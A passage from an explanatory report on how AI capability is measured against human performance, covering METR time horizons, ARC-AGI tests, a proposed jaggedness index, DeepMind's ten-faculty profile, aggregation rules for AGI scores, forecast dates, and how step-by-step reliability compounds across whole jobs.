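A fair comparison also has to consider the tools people had. ARC Prize ran Astra in another harness that let it write and run code, and Astra built maze solvers and planners for individual games. The human testers had no code interpreter, or even a scratch pad. ARC Prize therefore treats Astra's results in this harness as the combined performance of the model and its tools.

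### Which tasks are in the test

METR's tasks are self-contained, have clear success criteria and mostly involve software, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all economically valuable tasks. Horizons can also differ widely within software.

In Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* ("SWE" means software engineering), Ryan Greenblatt considered large programming tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. As of March 2026, he thought the 50% horizon on such tasks was about 20 times as long as on METR's suite, although he had previously expected a factor of about four. For a model with an 11-hour horizon on METR's suite, a factor of 20 gives 220 hours, or five and a half working weeks. Greenblatt's own estimate for the best public models ranged from a month to several years. He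 expected the horizon at 90% reliability to be much shorter.

Greenblatt's evidence comes partly from his own trials. He gave AI agents two software projects that he thought would take 3 to 30 person-years, and estimated that they completed 3 to 12 months of useful work on them. One of the resulting programs came close to or even beat a large commercial product in some respects, but it had bugs and missing features. Greenblatt had spent an hour or two writing instructions, and sometimes had to remind the agents to keep going. He also cites a C compiler (a program that translates code into a form computers can run) that Claude wrote almost entirely by itself. He doesn't name his two projects, so outsiders can't check his estimates.

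He attributes this to an agent's ability to write a set of tests, then repeatedly run its program against them and fix whatever fails. A bad decision wastes some time but rarely ruins the project. When he tried an AI research task, where progress depended on choosing good ideas, the agents made only a few days to a little over a week of progress.

One objection is that these tasks may be long only because they contain many short ones. By METR's rule, 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done 1,000 times, because people or AI agents could solve them in parallel. A software project with hundreds of unrelated features might be similar, and Greenblatt himself notes that a lot of software consists of many different things that need to get done. A total in person-years doesn't show whether a project is one long task or many short ones, because it adds up the labour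 however the work is divided.

The objection probably explains only part of the factor of 20. METR's example of a truly long task is debugging a complex system in which each fix exposes a new problem, and the parts of a compiler depend on one another in much the same way. Even if the objection were entirely right, an AI that cheaply finished a year's worth of small tasks would be very useful to an employer, though its success wouldn't show that it could carry out a year-long project that can't be split into small tasks.

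Horizons seem to be shorter on everyday work inside AI companies than on METR's suite, by a factor of two or three according to Greenblatt. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), OpenAI reported in November 2026 that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35% of those that would take four to eight. The success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that runs finished models. The agents thus fell just short of 50% even on two-to-four-hour tasks, whereas METR's lowest horizon estimate for the older Sol was 11.3 hours.

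In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from such company data that METR's chart badly overstates the length of real research tasks that AI can do. He is right that the chart shouldn't be read as a measure of office work, but part of the gap may come from whose working time is used to measure task length. METR's professionals start each task with little background, as a new hire would, so they take longer than somebody who knows the project. Three hours of work for an OpenAI engineer could take one of METR's professionals a day. OpenAI also warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved, which makes its figures hard to compare over time.

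METR has since widened its own choice of tasks. In September it tested Claude Opus 5.5 (METR, 2026) on five tasks, including one on judging conceptual arguments. On 20 November it published a larger update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that it adds much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Someone who tested only programming would miss both weaknesses.

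### What a claim of "human level" must state

With the conditions attached, a claim about Astra becomes much narrower: at maximum reasoning effort and with OpenAI's memory features switched on, it needed fewer moves than the median successful player on 96% of ARC-AGI-3 levels. Any claim that a system has reached human level should state:

- the exact model, its reasoning setting and the date of the test;
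- the success rate required and the number of attempts allowed;
- how the testers scored cheating and which runs they left out;
- the harness, including the model's memory, tools and budget;
- which tasks the test contained, how the testers chose them and how they judged success;
- who the human comparison group was, and what tools and background knowledge they had.

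## Measuring a capability profile against people

Raw scores on different tests are hard to compare, even when testers fix and publish all their conditions. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a Google model from 2025, averaged 13.2 out of 15 in a mathematics contest and solved 41% of a set of visual puzzles. We can't tell whether the second score is a weakness until we know how people did on the same puzzles. Morris and colleagues therefore propose converting each score into a distance from human performance and then calculating how much those distances vary. They call the result the jaggedness index, or J.

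### Choosing what goes into the profile

A capability profile needs a list of capabilities. Morris and colleagues describe three frameworks for compiling one, based on cognitive abilities, practical skills and deployed impacts.

A cognitive framework divides thinking into abilities such as reasoning and memory, as Hendrycks and colleagues do in their definition of AGI. Ten to twenty categories are enough, so the whole profile fits on the information sheet a company publishes with a model. But the categories come from human psychology and can miss abilities that only machines have. Researchers also have yet to show that a model that scores well on planning, for example, will plan well at work.

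Practical skills, such as coding or writing, are more relevant to somebody choosing a model for a job, and many benchmarks already test them. But it is hard to decide which skills to include. O*NET, the US government's database of occupations, lists 232 work activities, and its European counterpart ESCO lists about 14,000 skills. Anyone who picks 20 of those has to justify the choice, and the list will become outdated as AI changes jobs.

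The deployed-impacts framework starts from what people use AI for and what those uses are worth. Policymakers probably want to know this most, but the data are available only after a model is in use. Usage data may also miss weaknesses, because people stop giving a model the tasks it does badly.

The choice of framework affects whether a weakness shows up. In *Cognitive Dark Matter*, Mineault, Griffiths and Escola (2026) describe asking leading models of late 2025 to build a web app for practising three chess endgames, each winnable in one move. The models could write a board with draggable pieces, which a novice programmer might struggle to do, but they often filled it with impossible positions. In one app, Claude had already loaded a chess library that could have caught the error. A skills profile might record this as good coding with a bug. Mineault and colleagues see it as a failure of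 metacognition, the ability to monitor one's own thinking. Only a cognitive profile would list that ability. They add that newer models may no longer make this mistake.

### Calculating the jaggedness index

The next step is to choose a group of people and find the mean and standard deviation of their scores on each task. The standard deviation measures how widely individual scores spread around the mean. Morris and colleagues then calculate, for each task *i*,

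z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ))

Here xᵢ is the model's score, μᵢ is the human mean and σᵢ is the human standard deviation. The fraction is a z-score, the number of standard deviations the model is above or below the human mean. C is a limit, which is 3 in the paper's example. The "min" and "max" clip the z-score at that limit, so a model that is eight standard deviations above the mean counts as three above.

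They clip the scores because models can be so far ahead of people on some tasks that one result would outweigh the others. On a task no human can do, the z-score could be infinite. They concede that any limit is somewhat arbitrary and suggest tying it to a human percentile, such as the 99.9th, which corresponds to a z-score of about 3.1.

The jaggedness index is the standard deviation of the clipped z-scores:

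J = √( (1/N) × Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² )

N is the number of tasks, Σ is the sum over them, and z̄′ is the mean of the clipped z-scores. J ranges from 0 to C and is 0 if all the z-scores are equal.

Morris and colleagues work through an example with two tests. AIME 2025 is the mathematics contest, on which people averaged 6.24 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 3.5. ARC-AGI-1 is the first set of ARC puzzles, on which people averaged 64.2% with a standard deviation of 22.8 percentage points. Gemini 2.5 Pro's z-scores are therefore

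- mathematics: (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99
- visual puzzles: (41 − 64.2) / 22.8 = −1.02

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the z-scores, which here is 1.50. The table adds Gemini 3 Pro, the next model in the series, and an imaginary model that answers everything correctly.

| Model | AIME 2025 | z | ARC-AGI-1 | z | Mean z | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.20 | 1.99 | 41% | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
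| Gemini 3 Pro | 14.25 | 2.29 | 75% | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |
| Perfect scores | 15 | 2.50 | 100% | 1.57 | 2.04 | 0.47 |

J falls by 0.60 from one Gemini model to the next, which in this example means the profile became smoother. Morris and colleagues use the two tasks only to illustrate the method and leave measuring real models to later research, so the drop is not a finding about Gemini.

They also convert the z-scores into ranks. Gemini 2.5 Pro would be in roughly the top 3% of people in mathematics and the bottom 16% on the puzzles. These ranks assume that human scores follow a normal distribution, or bell curve, which can't be quite right because about 6% of people would then score above 100% on the puzzles.

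### Why J can fall when nothing has levelled out

The last row of the table shows the ceiling problem. A model with perfect scores on both tests has a J of 0.47, less than a third of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. But full marks don't show how much harder a question the model could have answered, so it may still be far better at mathematics than at visual puzzles. The 0.47 comes only from the human baselines, since full marks are 2.50 standard deviations above the human mean on one test and 1.57 on the other.

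The ceiling affects J well before a model reaches it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was only 1.8 points short of full marks in mathematics, so its z-score could rise by at most 0.51 there, compared with 2.59 on the puzzles. Any successor that improved a great deal on these tests had to make most of its gains on the puzzles, which would lower its J almost automatically. Gemini 3 Pro did get much better at the puzzles, but its mathematics may have improved just as much, and only a harder contest could show whether it did.

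A model can even lower its J by getting worse. If the imaginary model kept its perfect puzzle score but dropped to 11.74 in mathematics, both z-scores would be 1.57 and J would be 0. J also doesn't show how low the weakest score is, since z-scores of 2 and 0 give the same J as −1 and −3. J therefore only makes sense alongside the mean z-score, which Morris and colleagues also report, and preferably with the full profile.

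Harder tests would remove the ceiling, but clipping the z-scores imposes another. If a model's z-score rises from 3 to 8 in mathematics and from 0 to 1 on the puzzles, the gap grows from 3 to 7, and without clipping J rises from 1.5 to 3.5. With a limit of 3, the mathematics score stays at 3 and J falls to 1.0. A model that scored more than three standard deviations above the human mean on every task would have a J of 0, however uneven its scores were.

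This may not matter to an employer who wants to know where a model still falls short of staff. It matters much more for safety, where Morris and colleagues hope that large changes in J could give early warning of trouble, such as a sudden jump in hacking ability. J wouldn't change if the model was already past the limit before the jump.

Tasks that nearly everyone can do pose a similar problem at the other end of the scale. In plain visual recognition, GPT-6 Astra was about 22 points behind people. Its z-score would be about −2.2 if the human standard deviation were 10 points, but about −11, clipped to −3, if it were 2 points. When people's scores barely differ, a small error in estimating the standard deviation changes the z-score a lot. Yet these easy tasks are the ones that make AI look most jagged. Morris and colleagues mention an alternative to the standard deviation, the median absolute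 deviation, which is less affected by extreme scores. But it is zero whenever more than half of the people get full marks, so it can't be used as a divisor in those cases.

### Which tasks, which people and which tools

Adding a third task can reverse the trend in J, even though neither model's results on the first two tasks change. If people find the new task easy and both Geminis fail it so badly that their z-scores hit the lower limit of −3, J becomes 2.05 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.19 for Gemini 3 Pro. The newer model is then more jagged instead of less.

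AI companies' test suites may well leave out tasks like that. Mineault and colleagues examined the suites published with Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2, and found that they under-represent abilities such as metacognition, cognitive flexibility and social reasoning. They also think models are weak in these areas. If they are right, a J calculated from company benchmarks would be too low.

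The number of results matters as well as the selection. *GENSTRAT* (2026), a study of language models playing strategy games, measures jaggedness differently, by how far a model's results depart from what each game's general features would predict. When the researchers split their data at random and ranked nine models on each half, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.57, where 1 would mean the same order. The same two models, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen 3.5, were the most jagged in both halves, so the measure could identify extreme cases but was less reliable for the rest. J would need a similar check before anyone used it to rank models, and two tasks are far too few to run that check.

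J also gives every task the same weight, although users may meet some tasks, like the long spans of the bridge Gans describes, far more often than others. Morris and colleagues suggest separately measuring the jaggedness that users perceive and comparing it with the benchmark figure. A large difference could mean that the tests don't resemble real work, or that users haven't learned how to prompt the model.

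J also depends on which people the model is compared with. In the Gemini example, Morris and colleagues use an expert group for mathematics, AIME contestants, who qualify by doing well in an earlier contest. For the puzzles they use a general human average. Ordinary adults would do much worse at AIME. If they averaged 1 out of 15 with a standard deviation of 1.5, which are invented but not unreasonable figures, both Gemini models would reach the upper limit of 3 in mathematics. J would then be 2.01 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1.26 for Gemini 3 Pro, instead of 1.50 and 0.91. Mixing the two groups therefore makes both models look less jagged than they would if compared only with ordinary adults.

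Even with the same group of people, the result depends on which human performance the testers use as the baseline. ARC Prize originally compared each player of ARC-AGI-3 with the second-best human on every level. *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* explains that this rewarded luck, because a single unlucky choice early on could dominate a player's score. The scoring also capped each level at 100%, so a player who far exceeded the baseline on most levels but did poorly on one would still finish below 100%. ARC Prize has since adopted a baseline less sensitive to exceptional performances.

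A human average can also be low for reasons unrelated to ability. In *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a forum user asks why people did so poorly on the previous ARC test, where in some cases only two to five of nine participants found the intended solution. The puzzles may have been hard, but people also score badly when a puzzle is ambiguous or when they have little reason to keep trying. A model that outscores people under those conditions hasn't necessarily passed human ability.

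Finally, Morris and colleagues simplify by comparing a model without tools to people without tools. In practice, both have calculators, search engines and software. A model that is bad at arithmetic but can run code has no weakness in arithmetic for its user, so a bare model may have a much higher J than the product built on it. The product may instead have the higher J if its tools mostly help with what the model already does well. Morris and colleagues accept that the jaggedness of whole systems may be more relevant in practice.

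### DeepMind's ten-faculty profile

A second DeepMind team, whose members include Morris, proposed a method in March 2026 that keeps the profile instead of reducing it to an index. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties. Eight of them are basic:

- perception
- generation, meaning the production of text, speech or actions
- attention
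- learning
- memory
- reasoning
- metacognition
- executive functions, such as planning and holding back an impulse

The remaining two, problem solving and social cognition, draw on several of the other eight. The team expects a system with a serious weakness in any of the ten to fail at some real tasks that most people can do.

Their protocol requires several tests of each faculty in different formats, including some that people find easy and some near the limit of human ability. The questions must stay private so that no model can have seen the answers in training, and an independent party must check both the tests and the results. A large sample of people then takes the same tests under the same conditions. The sample should be demographically representative of adults who have finished upper secondary school (high school in the United States). Because the same people are tested on all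 ten faculties, the protocol avoids the mixture of experts and ordinary adults in the Gemini example.

For each faculty, Burnell and colleagues report the percentage of the human sample that the system outperforms. A system might beat 95% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning. They expect a system below the median on any faculty to struggle in at least some real situations, and one above the median on all ten faculties to do well in many. A system at the 99th percentile on all ten could match almost anyone in the sample, but they would want further checks before drawing conclusions, because no sample captures the full range of human ability.

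Probably well under half of people are above the median on all ten faculties. If the faculties were unrelated, only one person in 1,024 would be. They are positively correlated, so the true share is higher. A system could therefore fail an above-median-on-everything standard and still have a profile no worse than a typical person's.

Percentiles avoid some of J's problems. They don't require a bell curve or an arbitrary limit, and a reader can see which faculties are weak. But they have a ceiling, since a system that outperforms everybody gets the same percentile whether its margin is small or large. They also exaggerate small errors on easy tests. If 95 out of 100 people answer all 20 questions correctly, a system that misses one question outperforms at most five of them, and a system that misses all 20 may be only a few places lower. The harder questions that the protocol requires would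 help, but the profile should still show the raw scores.

Burnell and colleagues want every result to come with an estimate of its uncertainty. One source of uncertainty is randomness, because a model can give very different answers to the same task. Another is that a test may not measure the faculty it is meant to. Tools make this second problem worse, because a system that can search the web during a history test is demonstrating search, not memory. Unlike the Gemini example, the protocol still tests whole systems with their built-in tools, partly because companies often don't disclose how their systems work and the parts may be impossible to separate. Burnell and colleagues would settle the problem of tools test by test, and ask that the human participants at least get the same ones.

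### What researchers have measured since

Many of the necessary tests didn't exist when the framework came out. Google's *Measuring progress toward AGI*, which announced the framework, invited the public to design them for the five faculties where testing had the largest gaps: learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition. Google offered $200,000 in prizes through Kaggle, its data-science competition platform.

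*Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*, by zxsimon, describes Turn Bench, the entry that won the hackathon's prize for executive functions. In one set of games, the player either gathers resources by hand or spends several turns building a farm, and the goal changes partway through. Claude Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models, spent five days of game time on a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this had been a critical mistake but kept building. Another set resembles a simplified Pokémon battle in which the player has to work out which creatures beat which. All five people who tried those games found them trivial, while several models did badly.

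Turn Bench has probably found a real weakness in those models, but five people are too few to establish a percentile, let alone represent the adult population. zxsimon also doubts that the scores show the models' best performance, because results can change with the wording of the prompt, and says there is no evidence that success in the games carries over to real work.

DeepMind doesn't appear to have published a ten-faculty profile of any real system. The profiles in the paper by Burnell and colleagues describe hypothetical systems.

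The closest independent work casts some doubt on the faculties themselves. *CogBattery* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) gave 13 psychological tests to 54 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and compared the results with human data from earlier studies. One test was to repeat a list of digits. With nine digits in the original order, the models were right 75.0% of the time and people 32.7%. With three digits in reverse order, the models were right 61.1% of the time and people 96.1%. A single score for this test would average a strength with a weakness. The digits also stayed in the models' input the whole time, so the test didn't measure memory in them as it does in people.

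Hou and colleagues then checked whether psychologists' categories are useful for describing models. They sorted the 13 tests into five groups, such as working memory and metacognition, and tried to predict how a family of models would do on one test from its results on the others. Predictions using these groups were not reliably better than predictions using random groups. Most of the models were small by current standards, and 51 of the 54 answered without reasoning first, so the result may not hold for a model like Astra. If it does, a low "memory" score would describe how a system did on the particular memory tests it took, but would be of little use for predicting how it would do on others.

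## Turning a profile into one verdict and one date

Dating a milestone from ten separate scores requires an aggregation rule, a formula that turns a capability profile into one score or a yes-or-no verdict. Two people who accept the same profile can reach very different verdicts by using different rules.

Hendrycks and colleagues use the simplest rule. Each of their ten abilities is worth up to 10 points, and a system that earns all 100 counts as AGI. Adding up the points is the same as averaging the ten abilities with equal weights. Here each ability is shown as a percentage of the full 10 points:

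| Ability | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 80% | 90% |
| Reading and writing | 60% | 100% |
| Mathematics | 40% | 100% |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0% | 70% |
| Working memory | 20% | 40% |
| Long-term memory storage | 0% | 0% |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 40% | 40% |
| Visual processing | 0% | 40% |
| Auditory processing | 0% | 60% |
| Speed | 30% | 30% |
| **Average** | **27%** | **57%** |

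GPT-5's average was 58% in an earlier version of the paper.

Both models scored zero on the tests of memory storage, which check whether a system can retain what it learns, such as the ending of a story from yesterday or a format the user explained earlier in the week.

### When strengths make up for a missing ability

GPT-5 earned 30 more points than GPT-4. Some of them were in reasoning, vision and hearing, where GPT-4 had scored zero, but none were in memory storage, memory retrieval or speed. The average doesn't show this, because a point counts the same in every area.

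A system with full marks in nine abilities and no memory storage would score 90%. Hendrycks and colleagues use almost the same example to warn against relying on their total score. They say such a system would have a form of amnesia, and they recommend publishing the whole profile alongside the score.

The best argument for averaging is that strengths often make up for weaknesses. A model that can't store memories can reread a long record of earlier work, and one that misremembers facts can look them up. Hendrycks and colleagues call such workarounds "capability contortions". They argue that rereading is expensive and breaks down when a task depends on days or weeks of accumulated context. Rereading is still good enough for many tasks. A programmer who needs help for an afternoon may never notice the missing memory, but it would matter to an employer who wants the model to learn a job over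 several months.

### Stricter ways to average

Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, argues that a general intelligence needs adequate ability in every essential area. He replaces the ordinary average with a family of generalised means:

Mₚ = ( (1/n) × Σ max(sᵢ, ε)ᵖ )^(1/p)

Here n is the number of abilities, sᵢ is the score on ability *i*, and ε is a tiny floor that replaces any score of zero. The exponent p controls how far strengths can make up for weaknesses. Suppose a system has only two abilities and scores 90% and 10%:

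- With p = 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean, or ordinary average, which is 50%.
- As p approaches 0, it becomes the geometric mean, the square root of 90 × 10, which is 30%.
- With p = −1, it gives the harmonic mean, which is 18%.
- As p falls towards minus infinity, it approaches the lowest score, 10%.

Fourati calculates the mean for every value of p from −1 to 1 and averages the results, which gives an integrated score of 7% for GPT-4 and 24% for GPT-5. A system with the same score on every ability would get that score for every p, so GPT-5's fall from 58% to 24% comes entirely from its uneven scores.

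But much of the fall depends on the floor, the minimum score used in the calculation. A geometric mean multiplies the scores together, so without a floor a single zero would make the result zero. Fourati's published figures correspond to a floor of 0.0001%. The table compares them with figures recalculated from the current scores using a floor of 1%.

| Rule | GPT-4, floor 0.0001% | GPT-5, floor 0.0001% | GPT-4, floor 1% | GPT-5, floor 1% |
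|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 27% | 58% | 27% | 57% |
| Geometric mean | 0% | 16% | 9% | 39% |
| Harmonic mean | 0% | 0% | 2% | 9% |
| Integrated score | 7% | 24% | 12% | 36% |

GPT-5's geometric mean more than doubles, from 16% to 39%, although 1% is still almost no memory. The small revision to its profile makes a difference of about one point. For the same reason, raising memory storage from zero to 1% adds about 23 points to the geometric mean, while raising it from 1% to 30% adds only about 16, even though the second improvement matters more to anyone using the model. The integrated score rises more for the second step, by about 18 points compared with 12 for the first, but the first step still earns two-thirds as much.

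Fourati suggests treating the floor as the smallest competence a test can detect. By that definition, 0.0001% is far too low. Hendrycks and colleagues report scores in whole points, and memory storage is worth 10 points, so the lowest score above zero in that category is 10%. With a 10% floor, GPT-5's geometric mean would be 49%, not far below its ordinary average.

The integrated score also depends on the range of exponents. With Fourati's floor, GPT-5's mean is close to zero for nearly every negative p, so about half of the range contributes almost nothing. Averaging from 0 to 1 instead would have given an integrated score of about 45%. The data give no reason to prefer either range. Fourati chose his because more negative exponents make the mean depend almost entirely on the weakest ability, and because p = 1 can hide a severe weakness.

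He also checks his scores against other tests. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 10% and 18% on ARC-AGI-2, the puzzle test that preceded ARC-AGI-3, both closer to 24% than to 58%. GPT-4 scored about 6% on a hard set of reasoning questions, close to the 7% he gives it. But each comparison uses a single test, and a reasoning test can't confirm a score that depends so heavily on memory. The match was also unlikely to last. By October 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a website that pools predictions, expected the best ARC-AGI-2 score before 2027 to be 96.5%. A model could reach that level without storing any memories, and its integrated score would be far below its puzzle score.

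### How finely to divide the abilities

Fourati also applies his stricter means within each of the ten abilities. GPT-5's 70% for reasoning combines its scores on five skills, including a zero for adaptation, which means working out an unstated sorting rule from feedback. Adaptation is worth only one of the 100 points, but under an unweighted geometric mean the zero cuts the reasoning score from 70% to about 5%. Fourati finds similarly large drops in vision, hearing and speed, and concludes that even 24% is probably too high.

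The same calculation would also give people very low scores. Hearing also has five parts, one of which is keeping a musical beat. A well-educated adult with full marks on the other four and zero for rhythm would get 6% for hearing. If testers divide abilities finely enough, almost everybody will score zero on something. A geometric mean therefore makes sense only if every item is essential, which is plausible for memory but much less so for rhythm.

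Abilities missing from the list can matter even more. In a second exercise, Fourati applied his method to 17 existing benchmarks. Gemini 3 Pro's integrated score was 67%, so the stricter rule put it only five points below its ordinary average of 72%. But none of the 17 benchmarks tests whether a model remembers anything from one session to the next. Fourati accepts that no such percentage measures progress towards AGI unless the benchmarks cover every essential ability. Comparing the 67% with GPT-5's 24% therefore doesn't show that Gemini 3 Pro was nearly three times as general.

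### Giving some abilities more weight

Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, objects to the equal weights because they treat failures of speed and memory storage as equally serious. He argues that a slow system can still learn and reason over time, but a system that can't retain anything can't build on its experience.

He proposes weights based mainly on how closely each ability correlates with general intelligence in people, adjusted for which abilities depend on others. In his illustrative version, reasoning gets 14%, general knowledge and mathematics 13% each, and speed 6%. Memory storage gets 7%, down from 10% under equal weights. These weights raise GPT-5's score on the current profile from 57% to 64% because they favour the subjects it is best at. Reynolds's argument about memory would suggest a lower score.

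He stresses that other researchers could defend different weights, but no reasonable set would solve the problem. If memory storage has a weight of 7%, a system with no memory storage that is perfect at everything else scores 93%. To keep that system below 50%, memory would need more than half of the total weight, and the other nine abilities together would count for less than memory alone. Correlations found in people may also be a poor guide to models, because human categories predicted test results badly in the study by Hou and colleagues.

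Reynolds's other proposal deals with memory more directly. Testers would teach a system new material, check that it had learned it, and test it again after one, three and seven days in fresh sessions without notes or tools. A system that answered as well after a week as on the first day would get full marks for durable learning. This would catch a model that seems to remember only because the earlier conversation is still in its input. But it would penalise a product that keeps good notes, even if its user couldn't tell them from memory. The test is better suited to measuring what a model can do by itself than whether it can do a job.

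Hendrycks and colleagues' choice of rule doesn't affect the final verdict on AGI. No ability can score above 100%, so the arithmetic, geometric and harmonic means all reach 100% only when every ability does. The choice does affect how close a system appears to be, and it can change whether the system passes a lower threshold. If a company declared AGI at 85%, the system with nine perfect scores and no memory would pass with an ordinary average of 90%. It would fail with a geometric mean, which would be 63% with a floor of 1% and 25% with Fourati's floor.

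A simpler rule is to set a minimum for every ability and report which ones fall short. This needs no exponent and no invented value for zero. GPT-5 would fail any minimum above zero, and the reader would see that memory storage was the reason. But a pass-or-fail rule doesn't show progress until the last weak ability reaches its minimum. The ordinary average does, so reporting both is more useful than reporting either alone.

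### How unevenness spreads the dates

Strict and lenient rules also give different dates, and the distance between them depends on how jagged progress is. A hypothetical example shows by how much. Suppose AI matches people on each task in a long list at a different time, and these dates follow a normal distribution centred on the start of 2028. The date by which AI has matched people on a share *q* of the tasks is then

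date = 2028 + z × σ

where σ is the standard deviation of the dates in years, and z is the number of standard deviations below which a share *q* of a normal distribution lies. It is 0 for 50% of the tasks, 1.28 for 90% and 2.33 for 99%.

| Share of tasks matched | Dates spread widely (σ = 2 years) | Dates close together (σ = 6 months) |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2028.0 | 2028.0 |
| 90% | 2030.6 | 2028.6 |
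| 99% | 2032.7 | 2029.2 |

Two people can agree on when AI will master each task and still give different dates for human-level AI, if one requires half of the tasks and the other requires 99% of them. Their answers are 14 months apart when the tasks' dates are close together, and more than four and a half years apart when those dates are more spread out.

Another problem with requiring *every* task is that the date depends on the length of the list. With the two-year spread and independent dates, the last of 100 tasks would most likely be reached around 2033, and the last of 10,000 in the second half of 2035. The longer list delays the milestone by almost three years, even though the added tasks are of the same kind and the technology is unchanged.

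Real dates probably aren't independent, since one missing ability can delay many tasks at once. Suppose 5% of the tasks need lasting memory, and AI doesn't acquire it until the start of 2035. If the other tasks keep the two-year spread, the date for half of the list moves only from 2028.0 to 2028.1, but the date for 90% moves to 2031.2 and the date for 99% to 2035. Someone with a strict definition would then need to forecast little besides when AI acquires lasting memory, while someone with an undemanding definition could ignore it.

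Agreement on a date can also be misleading. In this example, one forecaster might centre the dates on 2028 and require 99% of the tasks, and another might centre them on late 2032 and require only half. With the two-year spread, both would predict AGI in the second half of 2032, even though they disagree by almost five years about when AI will match people on a typical task.

### What published forecasts disagree about

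Metaculus has two long-running questions about AGI. It first published the easier one as Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, and later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" to "weakly general AI". In the original wording, a single system has to pass four tests, all of them easy for a typical college-educated person:

- persuade judges in a conversation that it is human;
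- score at least 90% on sentences that take common sense to interpret;
- do as well as the top quarter of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data;
- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

Under this rule, the weakest result decides the verdict, so a system that passes three of the four tests still fails. Some of the conditions also have little to do with ability. A model trained on much of the web has probably seen more than ten SAT exams, which could disqualify it however good its mathematics was. Somebody also has to run the tests, or a developer has to state credibly that its system would pass them.

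The harder question, about the "first general AI system", uses tests that at least some people can pass. In the copy of the question in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, one test is a two-hour conversation in which judges can send images and audio as they try to expose the machine. The version archived by Longterm Wiki also includes a robotics test, assembling a model car. Hendrycks and colleagues leave physical skills out of their score, so a system could earn 100% on it and still not qualify.

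The Metaculus medians for both questions moved a good deal between June and October 2026:

| Question | Median on 20 June 2026 | Median on 26 October 2026 | Middle half of the October forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 23 June 2028 | 3 September 2027 | September 2026 to November 2029 |
| First general AI | February 2033 | 8 November 2030 | March 2028 to October 2036 |

In October the two medians were a little over three years apart. Largely the same kind of forecaster answered both questions on the same day, so most of the gap should come from their different definitions.

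The changes from June to October are different because the questions stayed the same. The median weakly general date moved almost ten months earlier, and the median first general date moved more than two years earlier. Forecasters evidently became more optimistic about progress, perhaps partly because of Astra's release in September. The gap between the two dates also shrank from about four and a half years to just over three. Forecasters may now expect the remaining abilities to arrive closer together, although a general speed-up would also shorten the gap.

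Forecasters haven't grown steadily more optimistic about the easier milestone. In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020) was 19 April 2027. The date then slipped by 14 months in less than ten months, and in October 2026 it was still later than in August 2025.

The October forecast for weakly general AI puts a quarter of the probability before 23 September 2026, a date that had already passed. Some of those forecasts may be out of date. But the answer to the question is the day somebody publicly describes a system that judges later accept, so some forecasters may also think that a qualifying system already exists. Their forecasts would then depend on how judges will rule as well as on what the technology can do.

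The median forecast on another Metaculus question is that it will take 28 months to get from weakly general AI to superintelligence. Counting from September 2027, that puts superintelligence in January 2030, ten months before the median date for the first general AI system. Medians from different questions don't have to be consistent, and only 357 people answered this one, compared with about 1,900 for first general AI. The order is still odd if general AI is supposed to be a step towards superintelligence, but it is less odd if AI is jagged, since a system might far outperform people at most intellectual work and still be unable to assemble a model car.

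## Judging worker-level performance: from tasks to whole jobs

An AI system can succeed at nearly every task in a job and still be unable to do the job, because the steps often depend on one another. An accountant who copies the wrong figure from an invoice will get the tax return wrong, however good she is at everything else. For work like this, averaging the scores is misleading. The right way to combine them is to multiply the chances of success on each step.

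### Twenty steps that all have to go right

Suppose a project has 20 steps, a mistake in any of them ruins the result, and success on one step doesn't change the odds on the next. A system that gets each step right 95% of the time will complete the project correctly about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

A more jagged system might get each of nineteen steps right 99% of the time and the remaining one only 20% of the time. Its average over the steps is also 95%, but its chance of completing the project is 0.99¹⁹ × 0.20, or about 17%. If a person who never fails takes over the weak step, the chance rises to 0.99¹⁹, or about 83%.

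| System | Average over the steps | Whole project, alone | Whole project, with a person doing one step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% on all 20 steps | 95% | 36% | 38% |
| 99% on 19 steps, 20% on one | 95% | 17% | 83% |

The jagged system is the worse of the two as a replacement for a worker and by far the better as an assistant.

People also make mistakes, so a system could match a human worker without being perfect. Somebody who gets each step right 99% of the time completes a 20-step project about 82% of the time.

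Real work also allows for corrections. If the system with 95% on every step noticed each failure and could retry once with the same odds, it would complete 95% of projects. The jagged system would complete only 36%, because that is its chance of passing its weak step in two tries. But a second try helps only if the system can tell that the first one failed, and if the failure was due to chance. GPT-5's failures on METR's tasks were often not due to chance.

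### GDPval: separate assignments

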